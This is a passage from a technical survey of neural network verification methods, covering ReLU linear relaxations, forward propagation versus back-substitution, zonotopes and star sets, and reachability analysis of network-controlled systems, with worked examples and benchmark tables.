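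| Hidden layers | Naive interval arithmetic | Neurify's relaxation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 nodes | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 50 and 50 nodes | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 512 and 512 nodes | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

They report these results as improvements of 104% to 126% because they divide the reduction in width by the new width instead of the old one. The overestimation must fall by at least as large a percentage as the width, since part of each width is the true range, which no method can remove. However, they label the baseline as naive interval arithmetic, which carries no expressions. If that label is right, the table shows the combined benefit of carrying expressions and using lines for straddling nodes.

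Wang and colleagues also state that their relaxation cuts overestimation error by a further 59.64% on average compared with ReluVal's method. This figure is closer to the comparison between lines and constants, but they do not say alongside it which networks or input ranges it covers, so readers cannot check it against the table.

They also compared running times on the fifteen ACAS Xu properties they had used to test ReluVal. Neurify cut the time for property 1 from 14,603 seconds to 459, and for property 2 from 117,243 to 16,492. It was slightly slower on property 12, which ReluVal had settled in about a tenth of a second. The mean of the fifteen listed speed-ups is about 16, not the stated 20, and the total time fell by a factor of about 9. The speed-up can't be attributed to the relaxation alone, because the times are for the complete tools and Neurify also splits straddling nodes into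 active and inactive cases using a linear solver, while ReluVal halves input ranges.

The cleanest test changed only ReluVal's relaxation and kept its halving of input ranges. With a limit of 600 seconds per image, the modified ReluVal decided 15% more cases on average on the three digit-recognition networks, proving the property or finding a violation. This gain is much smaller than one might expect from the running times on ACAS Xu. Halving input ranges works poorly with 784 inputs, whichever bounds are used.

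### How much the choice of lower line matters

Zhang and colleagues compared the area rule (CROWN) with parallel lines (Fast-Lin) on trained image classifiers. For each of 100 test images they computed a certified radius, the largest change to the image for which the method can prove that the network will not switch to a chosen wrong class. A larger radius means tighter bounds. On a four-layer digit network with 1,024 nodes per layer, CROWN's average radius was 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's, depending on how they measured the size of a change. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, it was 26% larger. CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long, plausibly because its lower and upper bounds no longer share coefficients.

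So the area rule does better on average in these networks, even though it does worse in example A. It is a reasonable default when the analyst doesn't know how later layers will use the node.

The experiments with Fast-Lin also give an idea of how much any choice of lower line could achieve. Weng and colleagues compared it with linear programs, which can use the whole triangle at each node, and on very small digit networks with the exact answer from Reluplex. In these results the radius is the largest change allowed to every pixel at once:

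| Digit network | Fast-Lin | Linear programs | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 nodes | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 |
| 3 layers of 20 nodes | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 nodes | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | not feasible |
| 3 layers of 1,024 nodes | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | not feasible |

On the two small networks, linear programming closed only 2% and 4% of the gap between Fast-Lin and the exact radius. Most of the gap remains even with the smallest convex region around every ReLU, so a better lower slope could not have removed it. The difference between Fast-Lin and linear programming was larger when Weng and colleagues measured input changes by their Euclidean length. On the two-layer network of 20 nodes, Fast-Lin then certified a radius of 0.628, and the best linear programs certified 0.918.

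The main argument for using only one lower line is speed. On the two-layer network with 1,024 nodes per layer, linear programming gave a radius about 10% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took 20.8 seconds per image instead of 156 milliseconds. Solving the linear programs became infeasible on networks with more than 4,000 nodes.

### The same lines in 2026

Eight years later, the basic relaxation has not changed. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, call it the "standard triangle relaxation", with the upper line fixed and the lower slope free between 0 and 1. Their tool starts from CROWN's fixed slopes and then optimises them. They say the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, are based on this form of analysis.

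Researchers have also applied the relaxation in other settings. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, bound the worst reconstruction error of a network that decodes images sent over a wireless channel. The network's nodes multiply negative inputs by a learned slope instead of returning zero, and the usual ReLU lines are the special case where that slope is zero. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies the 0-or-1 rule in transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

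*Certified but Private* (2026) relies on the lines being easy to check. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince a client of a network's guarantee without revealing the weights. For each straddling ReLU, the proof must show that the upper line meets the curve at l and u, and that the lower slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0. The first condition is enough to make the upper line a valid bound, because the ReLU is convex and a line through two points of a convex graph lies above the graph between them. The second allows only slopes 0 and 1, which excludes the parallel lines of Fast-Lin and Neurify, although they are equally sound.

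## Carrying the bounds through the layers

The lines at a straddling node bound its output in terms of its own pre-activation. To bound the network's output, the analysis must combine the lines of many nodes into one expression in the inputs. Forward propagation starts at the inputs and expresses every node in terms of them. *Back-substitution* starts at the output and rewrites the output layer by layer until only inputs remain. The two methods can give quite different bounds, even with the same lines at every node.

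### Forward propagation

ReluVal and Neurify both work forwards through the layers. At each node, they combine the previous nodes' lower and upper expressions according to the signs of the weights. This gives the node's own expressions, L and U, which they evaluate to get the numerical bounds l and u. If straight lines bound the ReLU, a node whose input range crosses zero then passes on αL and u(U − l)/(u − l). Neither line has a negative slope, so these expressions are still valid lower and upper bounds.

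One pass gives bounds for every node. The weakness of the method appears when two nodes share a straddling node. Let x lie in [−2, 1], let h = ReLU(x), and let p = h + 3 and q = h + 1. The difference p − q is always 2. With a lower slope of 0, the bounds on h are 0 and (x + 2)/3, so forward propagation computes

3 ≤ p ≤ 3 + (x + 2)/3 and 1 ≤ q ≤ 1 + (x + 2)/3.

The lower bound on p − q is then 3 − 1 − (x + 2)/3, which falls to 1 at x = 1. The upper bound rises to 3 at the same point, so the computed range is [1, 3]. Parallel lines narrow this range only to [4/3, 8/3], and a lower line with slope 1 widens it to [0, 4].

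No choice of lower slope makes the range exact, because the lower bound on p − q replaces h with its lower line in p and its upper line in q, although h has only one value for each x. This is another case of the dependency problem, with a hidden node as the shared quantity.

### Back-substitution

Zhang and colleagues use back-substitution in CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues use it in DeepPoly, which they introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). For each node, both methods store only the lines that bound it in terms of its own pre-activation, and computing these lines requires l and u in advance. Computing a lower bound on an output y then takes four steps.

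1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each node's output by a line in its pre-activation. If the node's coefficient is positive, use the lower line. If it is negative, use the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and add up the coefficients of each node.
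4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain, then evaluate the expression over the box.

For an upper bound, step 2 uses the opposite line. Both bounds are sound because step 2 can only lower the expression for a lower bound or raise it for an upper bound, and step 3 is exact.

In the small example, p − q = (h + 3) − (h + 1) = 2. The h terms cancel, so the analysis needs no linear bound on h and the result is exact.

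To show that a classifier always scores class c higher than class t, Zhang and colleagues suggest back-substituting the difference between the two scores instead of bounding each score separately.

Step 3 needs more care in a network with skip connections, where a node may feed several later layers. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extend both directions to such networks. For each node, their backward algorithm tracks how many later nodes are still to be processed, and replaces the node only when that count reaches zero. By then the coefficients from all routes have been added together.

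### Where the two directions differ

Xu and colleagues include a small numerical example with two hidden layers. The inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and the network computes

g₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), g₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

r₁ = ReLU(4g₁ − 2g₂), r₂ = ReLU(2g₁ + g₂) and y = r₂ − 2r₁.

The pre-activation bounds are [−5, 7] for g₁, [−10, 18] for g₂ and [−36, 28] for r₁. The node r₂ is always active because the outputs of g₁ and g₂ are never negative. For every node whose input range crosses zero, the lower linear bound has slope 0.

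To find a lower bound on y, back-substitution starts with r₁, whose coefficient is −2. It uses the upper line, r₁ ≤ (7/16)(4g₁ − 2g₂ + 36), which gives

y ≥ 2g₁ + g₂ − (7/8)(4g₁ − 2g₂ + 36) = −1.5g₁ + 2.75g₂ − 31.5.

The coefficient of g₁ is now negative, so we replace g₁ with its upper line, which is at most 7. The coefficient of g₂ is positive, so we replace g₂ with its lower line, 0. The bound is −1.5 × 7 − 31.5 = −42.

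Forward propagation bounds r₁ and r₂ separately, so the two g₁ terms never combine into one with coefficient −1.5. Instead, the bound uses g₁'s upper line with coefficient −3.5 and its lower line with coefficient 2, which gives −3.5 × 7 − 31.5 = −56.

| Method | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−56, 32] |
| Forward propagation | [−56, 24.29] |
| Back-substitution with the same lines | [−42, 24.29] |
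| True range | [−33, 18.86] |

The network reaches its true minimum at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.5 and its true maximum at x₁ = 6/7, x₂ = 3. The two directions give the same upper bound because g₁ and g₂ each appear in it with only one sign.

Suppose the routes from a node to the output have positive coefficients that add up to P and negative ones that add up to −N. For the lower bound, forward propagation takes P times the node's lower line minus N times its upper line, while back-substitution takes P − N times just one of the lines. At any given input, back-substitution therefore gives a lower bound that is higher by the gap between the lines multiplied by the smaller of P and N. For g₁ this is 7 × 2 = 14, the difference between −56 and −42.

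### Recovering cancellations in a forward pass

A forward pass can also keep these cancellations if it records the error of each straddling node separately. Henriksen and Lomuscio use this method, called error-based symbolic interval propagation, in their tool VeriNet (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, 2020). They credit the method to a later version of Neurify's code.

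With parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin, a straddling node's output is λp + e, where p is the node's value before the ReLU, λ is the common slope and e is the unknown error. Each node stores one expression in the network's inputs, assuming every earlier e is 0. For each earlier straddling node, it also stores the largest amount by which that node's e could change the present node's value, with its sign.

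The method finds l by adding all the negative entries to the expression and taking the minimum over the box, and finds u by adding all the positive entries and taking the maximum. At a straddling node, it multiplies the expression and the existing entries by λ and appends a new entry of −ul/(u − l). At a linear layer, it applies the layer's signed weights to both the expressions and the entries.

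In the example with p and q, h is x/3 plus an error of at most 2/3. Both p and q have the entry 2/3 for this error. Subtracting one from the other leaves the expression 2 and an error entry of 0, so the computed range is exact. If the method turned p and q into separate upper and lower bounds before subtracting, the computed range would again be 4/3 to 8/3.

Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore subtract one class score's entries from the other's, then add up only the differences of one sign. Their lemma adds the negative differences, but proving that one score stays below another requires an upper bound, which uses the positive differences.

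When the upper and lower lines are parallel, replacing the lower line with the upper one only adds a constant, so error-based propagation gives the same bounds as back-substitution with the same lines. It cannot make full use of other lower slopes, because it uses one number per node to cover the largest gap between the two lines. With a lower slope of 0, that gap reaches u at the right end of the input range, and the node again has the constant bounds 0 and u.

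Kern and colleagues use a third method, taken from the tool NeuroDiff. It treats selected straddling nodes as fresh variables, stores a lower and an upper expression for each, and at the end substitutes one or the other depending on the sign of the variable's coefficient. Making h a fresh variable makes p − q exact here. Unlike the free variables that leave h₁ unconstrained in example A, a fresh variable stays linked to x through its stored expressions. The lower and upper lines need not be parallel, and the method needs only one forward pass.

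However, a fresh variable hides the earlier variables it depends on. If a later node combines h with x, the terms in x cannot cancel until the final substitution. The stored expressions also refer only to the inputs, so they lose any dependence of one fresh variable on another. Each new variable also makes all later expressions longer, which is why Kern and colleagues cap the total number.

### Separate lines for the lower and upper expressions

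One advantage of forward propagation is that Neurify can relax each node's two expressions separately, using ReLU(L) ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ ReLU(U). Back-substitution cannot do this because its lines are functions of p and must be valid for every p between l and u.

The cases depend on the ranges of the two expressions, [l₁, u₁] for L and [l₂, u₂] for U. The node straddles zero if l₁ < 0 < u₂. Its lower bound then depends only on whether L is ever positive, and its upper bound only on whether U is ever negative.

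| Condition on L | Condition on U | New lower expression | New upper expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ ≤ 0 | l₂ < 0 | 0 | u₂(U − l₂)/(u₂ − l₂) |
| u₁ ≤ 0 | l₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | U |
| u₁ > 0 | l₂ < 0 | u₁L/(u₁ − l₁) | u₂(U − l₂)/(u₂ − l₂) |
| u₁ > 0 | l₂ ≥ 0 | u₁L/(u₁ − l₁) | U |

Wang and colleagues list the cases in the same order, but their list contains misprints. It swaps the conditions of the second and third cases and gives the wrong sign for the minimum of U in the fourth.

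Example A illustrates three of the cases. With parallel lines at the first node, y has the lower bound L = −2x/3 and the upper bound U = (2 − 2x)/3.

- If y enters another ReLU, L ranges over [−2/3, 4/3] and U over [0, 2]. This is the fourth case, so the upper expression stays as it is.
- If y − 1 enters, the ranges are [−5/3, 1/3] and [−1, 1], and both expressions need a line. The largest errors are 0.28 below and 0.5 above, whereas a shared pair of lines over [−5/3, 1] would have an error of 0.625 on each side.
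- If y − 1.5 enters, L is never positive, and the first case applies.

In the second case, L is never positive and U is never negative, so there is no input at which the bounds determine whether the node is active. This requires a much wider gap between the expressions.

Separate lines never have a larger maximum error than shared ones, because each covers a range inside [l, u]. The new upper expression is also at least as tight at every input. The new lower expression can be looser where L is positive, because its slope is smaller.

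### How errors compound

The weights carry an early error into later layers. Suppose the absolute weights entering each node add up to 4, every straddling node's lines have slope 1/2, and the gap between L and U is equally wide at every node of a layer. In forward propagation, that gap then doubles with each further layer. After ten layers it is 1,024 times as wide, before counting any new error. Back-substitution can give a much narrower gap because it adds the positive and negative routes, which can partly cancel, before it takes the absolute value of the coefficient.

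Wang and colleagues write that the final output error is exponential in the error introduced at each node. The appendix section they cite as proof covers only the error at a single node. If the lines are fixed, however, the final error is proportional to each node's error and exponential in the number of layers.

The second effect is that errors in early layers loosen the relaxations in later ones. These errors push l down and u up, and the relaxation's lines depend on both bounds. If both bounds of a straddling node move outwards by δ, its largest error, −ul/(u − l), grows by between δ/2 and δ, because its rate of growth, (u² + l²)/(u − l)², always lies between 1/2 and 1.

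Loose bounds can also make a stable node straddle, as in example A. A further ReLU that receives y is always active, since y is never negative, but whether the analysis can establish this depends on the bounds it used for the first node, h₁:

| Bounds on h₁ | Computed range of y | Largest error of the upper line at the next node |
|---|---|---|
| Constants 0 and 1 | [−1, 3] | 0.75 |
| Upper line, slope 0 | [−1, 2] | 0.67 |
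| Upper line, slope 1/3 | [−2/3, 2] | 0.5 |
| Upper line, slope 1 | [0, 2] | 0 |

In the first three rows the next node is *falsely straddling*. Its relaxation adds an error that has nothing to do with the network's behaviour, and this error may make nodes in the following layer straddle too. (Neurify would avoid the error on the upper side in these rows, but not the one on the lower side.)

Better bounds also help at nodes whose true input range crosses zero. In the network of Xu and colleagues, the pre-activation of r₁ never exceeds 22, but its computed upper bound is 28. Replacing 28 with 22 and repeating the back-substitution raises the lower bound on y from −42 to −34.55. The true minimum is −33, so this change removes more than four fifths of the error in the lower bound.

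### The cost of bounds for hidden nodes

Back-substitution needs l and u for every hidden node because the lines that bound the node's ReLU depend on them. The tightest way to get these bounds is to treat each hidden node as an output and back-substitute from there. Each layer's bounds depend on those of the layers before it, so the analysis works forwards through the network and makes a backward pass from every layer. Kern and colleagues point out that the number of substitution steps therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

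Zhang and colleagues report that the total computation for a fully connected network with m layers of n nodes grows at most in proportion to m²n³. When the network has few outputs, nearly all of this computation goes to bounding the hidden nodes. In a network with 1,000 inputs, six hidden layers of 1,000 nodes and 10 outputs, computing one set of bounds for the sixth hidden layer requires five products of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the fifth layer requires four, and so on. That makes 15 products of a billion multiplications each, or 15 billion in all. The 10 outputs need six much smaller products, about 60 million multiplications in total, so the hidden nodes take 250 times as much work as the outputs.

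Xu and colleagues compare the methods by how many ordinary passes through the network each one roughly costs:

| Method | Approximate cost in ordinary passes |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | A small constant |
| Forward propagation | Number of inputs that vary |
| Back-substitution with hidden bounds already known | Number of outputs |
| Back-substitution for hidden nodes as well | Number of hidden nodes and outputs |

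Forward propagation therefore suits the ACAS Xu networks better than image networks. Error-based propagation adds an entry to every list for each earlier straddling node. If most nodes straddle zero, the work again grows as m²n³, so this method saves a lot of work only when few nodes do.

A common compromise is to use a cheaper method for the hidden nodes and back-substitute only from the outputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which plain intervals supply the hidden bounds before the backward pass. It costs little, but loose intervals make every line looser. Xu and colleagues also try forward propagation for the hidden nodes. They tested a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences and had no special training for robustness. The table gives the share of test sentences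 that the network classifies correctly and for which each method proved that replacing words by synonyms cannot change the answer:

| Method | Up to 1 word replaced | Up to 6 words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Forward propagation | 60.6% | 35.0% |
| Forward propagation, then back-substitution from the output | 65.0% | 38.7% |

The network's ordinary accuracy was 82.0%. The final backward pass added about four percentage points, much less than switching from plain intervals to linear expressions did. All three methods proved almost nothing on an LSTM, an older type of language network.

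When training a network for provable robustness, Xu and colleagues prefer plain intervals for the hidden nodes. They also reduce the number of outputs to one by bounding the training loss instead of a score for each class. For one image classifier with ten classes, this cut the time for a pass through the training data from 133 seconds to 56, compared with 15 seconds for ordinary training.

Tools that need tight hidden bounds can still skip tightening l and u for nodes that plain intervals already prove stable, because a stable node's expression does not depend on them. GPUPoly, presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, combines interval analysis with back-substitution on graphics processors. It is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks, but the running time is the same on networks trained on adversarial examples found by projected gradient descent.

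Back-substitution consists mainly of matrix products, which graphics processors handle well. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses it to bound many subproblems in parallel. Even on one processor core, Zhang and colleagues analysed a network of more than 10,000 nodes in about a minute. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, still describe this kind of bound tightening as common and lightweight. It takes little computation compared with solving a linear program for every hidden node. Some tools also optimise the lower slopes for the hidden bounds together with those for the output bounds.

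## Zonotopes and star sets

Separate bounds on each output can show that one score stays below a limit, but they are not enough when another calculation starts from the outputs. For example, a network that steers a vehicle produces commands that change the vehicle's position and speed, which become the network's next inputs. The analysis then needs a set that records how the outputs depend on one another and on the starting state. Zonotopes and star sets are two common ways to represent such a set. Methods based on either one carry the set forwards through the layers, but they treat straddling nodes differently.

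### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + g₁e₁ + … + gₚeₚ, with each eᵢ anywhere in [−1, 1].

Here c is the centre, the eᵢ are error symbols, and each generator gᵢ is a list of numbers giving the effect of eᵢ on every coordinate. An input box is a zonotope with one symbol per input. Nodes that depend on the same input share its symbol, so their terms can cancel in later layers. Multiplying the centre and generators by a linear layer's weight matrix, then adding the layer's constants to the centre, gives the layer's output set exactly. The range of a coordinate is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

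Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied zonotopes to neural networks in *AI2* (2018), where they wrote each ReLU as two cases, one for each sign of its input. The part of a zonotope on one side of zero is usually not a zonotope, so this approach needs further approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, criticise AI2's general-purpose method of joining the cases as slow and imprecise. Their own tool, DeepZ, encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram instead. For a straddling node with pre-activation p, the output becomes

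z = λp + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

and e is a new error symbol. These are the parallel lines of Fast-Lin and Neurify, with μ + μe covering the gap between them. The term λp keeps all the old symbols, so the output still depends on the inputs. The new symbol represents only the uncertainty about this one node. Recent work such as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still adds one symbol per straddling node.

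In example A, x lies in [−2, 1], so x = −1/2 + 3e₁/2. The straddling node has λ = 1/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives

h₁ = x/3 + 1/3 + e₂/3 = 1/6 + e₁/2 + e₂/3,

y = h₁ − x = 2/3 − e₁ + e₂/3.

The absolute coefficients add up to 4/3, so the computed range of y is [−2/3, 2], as with parallel lines.

Singh and colleagues chose this slope because it minimises the parallelogram's area, which is 2 here. A parallelogram with slope 1, between the lines x and x + 2, has an area of 6 but gives the exact range, 0 ≤ h₁ − x ≤ 2. As with the choice of lower slope, the area at one node is only a rough guide to the output bound.

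### Star sets

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a triangle. In example A it allows h₁ to be as low as −2/3, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with star sets. A star set has the form

c + Vα, for all α with Cα ≤ d,

where α is a list of variables and V is a matrix. The linear constraints Cα ≤ d can describe any polytope, whereas a zonotope's symbols always fill a box. A linear layer changes only c and V. Intersecting the star with a half-space Hx ≤ g adds the constraint HVα ≤ g − Hc.

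At a straddling node, the star gains one variable for the node's output and the three constraints of the triangle relaxation. In example A, the variables are x and h₁. Minimising and maximising y = h₁ − x by linear programming gives the exact range [0, 2], as expected from the triangle.

With more than one straddling node, the star can overestimate too. In example B, the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and

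s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], and the true range of s is [0, 2]. The zonotope gives s = 1 + x₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2, whose range is [−1, 3]. The star gives 0 ≤ s ≤ x₁ + 2, so its range is [0, 3]. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, each triangle allows an output of 1.5, although both nodes return 1.

### Polynomial and constrained zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the symbols, so the analysis can approximate a ReLU with a curve. For a node with bounds −u and u, the zonotope's straight line is off by up to u/4 in either direction. The quadratic p/2 + p²/(2u) + u/16 stays within u/16 of the ReLU, so the maximum error at the node is a quarter as large.

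The gain at the output can be smaller. In example B, the two quadratics add up to x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + 1/4, with a total error of up to 1/4:

| Set | Computed range of s |
|---|---|
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] |
| Polynomial zonotope with these quadratics | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| Star with two triangles | [0, 3] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

The excess at each end falls from 1 to 0.5. This assumes the analyst can find the polynomial's exact range, which is easy here but hard with many symbols. Bounding each term separately would give [−1, 2.5].

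Another extension puts linear constraints on the symbols. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have extended these constrained zonotopes from equations to inequalities. Adding z ≥ 0 and z ≥ p to a node's parallelogram cuts it down to the triangle. The result is equivalent to a star set, and in example A its exact range is [0, 2] instead of [−2/3, 2]. However, computing this tighter range requires solving an optimisation problem instead of adding up coefficients.

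### Sums against linear programs

DeepZ's running time at a node is proportional to the number of symbols, which grows as wider input ranges make more nodes straddle zero. Singh and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden nodes, trained for robustness. As the allowed change per pixel rose from 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds and the share of images DeepZ proved robust fell from 97% to 37%. On a network with 88,500 hidden nodes, DeepZ took 133 seconds on average and proved robustness in 97% of cases at 0.1.

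Finding the range of a pre-activation over a star takes two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, so these programs can grow to 305 variables and 910 constraints. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reduces the work by computing exact ranges only for nodes whose input range might cross zero.

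Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 ACAS Xu cases in which the property holds:

| Method | Cases proved | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, as in DeepZ | 5 | about 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Two lines per node, as in DeepPoly | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Star with triangles | 16 | 6 to 14 |
| Exact star, on 90 cores | 17 | 6 to 1,481 |

NNV's developers rewrote DeepZ and DeepPoly inside the tool. Their version of DeepPoly solves an optimisation problem for each node, so its running times are weak evidence of how fast back-substitution is in other programs.

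The star's advantage was smaller on a digit network with five hidden layers and 140 nodes. For one test image, the zonotope certified a change of 0.00248 per pixel and the star 0.00269, while the exact limit was 0.0036. The star closed about a fifth of the gap between the zonotope's result and the exact limit. On networks with one hidden layer, both methods certified the same change.

### Order reduction

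A long calculation can collect more symbols than a program can handle efficiently. Order reduction, named after the ratio of symbols to coordinates, replaces some of the generators with a box that contains everything they can produce. For each coordinate, the program adds up the absolute values of the replaced generators' coefficients and uses the total as the coefficient of a new symbol for that coordinate. This creates up to n new symbols for a zonotope with n coordinates, so it only helps when it replaces more than n old ones.

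The box is sound, but it discards the link between coordinates that shared a symbol. Suppose two nodes in a later layer each copy h₁ from example A. Both contain the term e₂/3, which cancels when the network subtracts one from the other. If the program boxes e₂, each copy gets its own error of up to 1/3, and the computed difference can be as large as 2/3 instead of 0. Boxing both e₁ and e₂ for the pair (x, h₁) adds more error. The range of y = h₁ − x grows to [−5/3, 3], which is wider than the [−1, 3] from constant bounds.

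Programs therefore tend to box the generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, since these carry little information about how coordinates vary together. Right after a ReLU layer, each new error affects only one node, so a box can store these errors without loss. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) combines a zonotope with such a box and turns the box back into ordinary symbols before the next linear layer.

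### Exact star reachability

Stars can also give exact results, because intersecting a star with a half-space produces another star. When a node's input range crosses zero, the exact algorithm of Tran and colleagues cuts the star where the pre-activation is zero. It leaves the active part unchanged and sets the node's output to zero in the inactive part. The final reachable set is the union of the resulting stars.

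Example A needs two stars, one for x in [0, 1], where the output is 0, and one for x in [−2, 0], where the output is −x. Together they give the exact output range [0, 2]. Example B needs four stars, one for each combination of active and inactive nodes, and their union also gives the exact range [0, 2].

N straddling nodes can produce 2ᴺ stars, but usually produce far fewer. In one ACAS Xu test, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars from a network with 300 hidden nodes. The variables of an exact star still refer to the network's inputs, so the constraints of an unsafe star describe exactly which inputs cause the violation. For a modified property that the network violates, 60 of the 421 stars reached the unsafe region, and their program built the complete set of counterexamples from these in about a second.

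*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a much faster version of this method, implemented in the tool nnenum. For each star, nnenum also keeps a zonotope that contains it. Bounds computed from the zonotope by simple sums often show whether a node is active, and nnenum solves a linear program only when they do not. nnenum cannot cut the zonotope exactly after a split, but it can sometimes narrow the ranges of the symbols. In example A, the condition x ≥ 0 narrows the input range from [−2, 1] to [0, 1]. In example B, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 removes half of the input square, but the smallest box around the remaining half is still the whole square, so the zonotope does not get tighter.

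Bak and colleagues tested the changes on 180 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of ten minutes each. Exploring one path to the end before starting another solved about 120 cases. Adding the zonotope and a sample point whose signs are known raised this to about 145. With further improvements and 12 parallel threads, nnenum solved all 180. NNV's star with triangles solved only 68, though it had solved 16 of 17 in the earlier test. All 17 of those cases were safe, but some of the 180 violate their property, and an overapproximation cannot prove a violation.

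The number of paths still limits the exact method. On a property with 338,600 paths, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576 seconds. On another property, which covers the network's entire input space, nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths and took over an hour and a half to find a violation.

### Mixed strategies

Splitting every node whose input range crosses zero wastes time when a loose overapproximation is enough for the proof. A later paper on the tool, *nnenum* (2021), therefore uses fast overapproximations and refines them by splitting.

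According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), NNV first runs sample inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star, then a tighter approximation and, where possible, the exact method. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains that the relaxed star contains the star with triangles, which in turn contains the exact set. A property proved at any stage therefore holds for the exact set.

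CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes and processes many of them at once on a graphics processor. It splits both inputs and nodes, and it also narrows the set of inputs that could be unsafe. Shared symbols make this narrowing possible. Suppose the analyst wants to prove y ≤ 1.5 in example A. A violation requires

2/3 − e₁ + e₂/3 > 3/2.

Since e₂ is at most 1, this implies e₁ < −1/2, so x < −1.25. Three quarters of the input range is now known to be safe, so the tool only has to analyse [−2, −1.25] again.

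### Networks used as controllers

When a network controls a physical system (the plant), it reads the plant's state and returns a command, usually at fixed time steps. The analysis computes a set of possible commands, uses the plant's equations to find the possible next states, and passes these back to the network, so any overestimation at one step becomes part of the input at the next.

The overestimate can grow quickly when the analysis loses the link between state and command. Suppose the next state is x + v and the command is v = −x/2, so that the state halves at each step. Starting from [−1, 1], interval arithmetic treats x and v as independent and computes [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, it computes a range of about [−58, 58], while the true range is [−1/1,024, 1/1,024]. A zonotope or star expresses x and v in the same variables, with x = e₁ and v = −e₁/2, so it computes the next state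 as e₁ − e₁/2 = e₁/2 and stays exact.

Straddling nodes still add errors. Suppose the output y of example A becomes the next x. The true set of states goes from [−2, 1] to [0, 2], then to the single value 0. The zonotope gives [−2/3, 2] after the first step. Because this range includes negative values, the node appears to straddle zero again when it should always be active, and the second step gives [−1/2, 2/3]. The star is exact at both steps.

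Whether such errors grow depends on the whole loop. If each step adds an error δ and multiplies earlier errors by 0.9, the total after 50 steps is about 10δ, compared with about 1,160δ if the factor is 1.1. The description of the set also grows. With 20 straddling nodes per step, 50 steps add 1,000 symbols to a zonotope, or 1,000 variables and 3,000 constraints to a star. Order reduction limits the size but adds further errors.

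The tool paper *NNV* (2020) says that stars can eliminate the "explosion of conservativeness" of an earlier polyhedron method when the plant is linear. A nonlinear plant needs its own overapproximation, which is another source of error besides the network.

### Results from the ARCH competitions

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition that includes a category for plants with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV on 12 benchmarks. CORA and NNV were slightly faster than before on some of them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a round with the same benchmarks and hardware, but without NNV.

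CORA uses polynomial zonotopes in this competition, and JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with polynomial approximations of the plant, and immrax uses CROWN with intervals or polytopes. In 2026, CORA proved or refuted the property in 21 of its 23 listed cases, CROWN-Reach in 21 of 22, JuliaReach in 15 of 17 and immrax in all 6. These totals can't be used to rank the tools, because the lists differ and some cases use simplified conditions.

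The harder cases show how much work it took to control the overestimation. The table gives the time for a proof and, where the report states it, the number of pieces into which the tool divided the initial states:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
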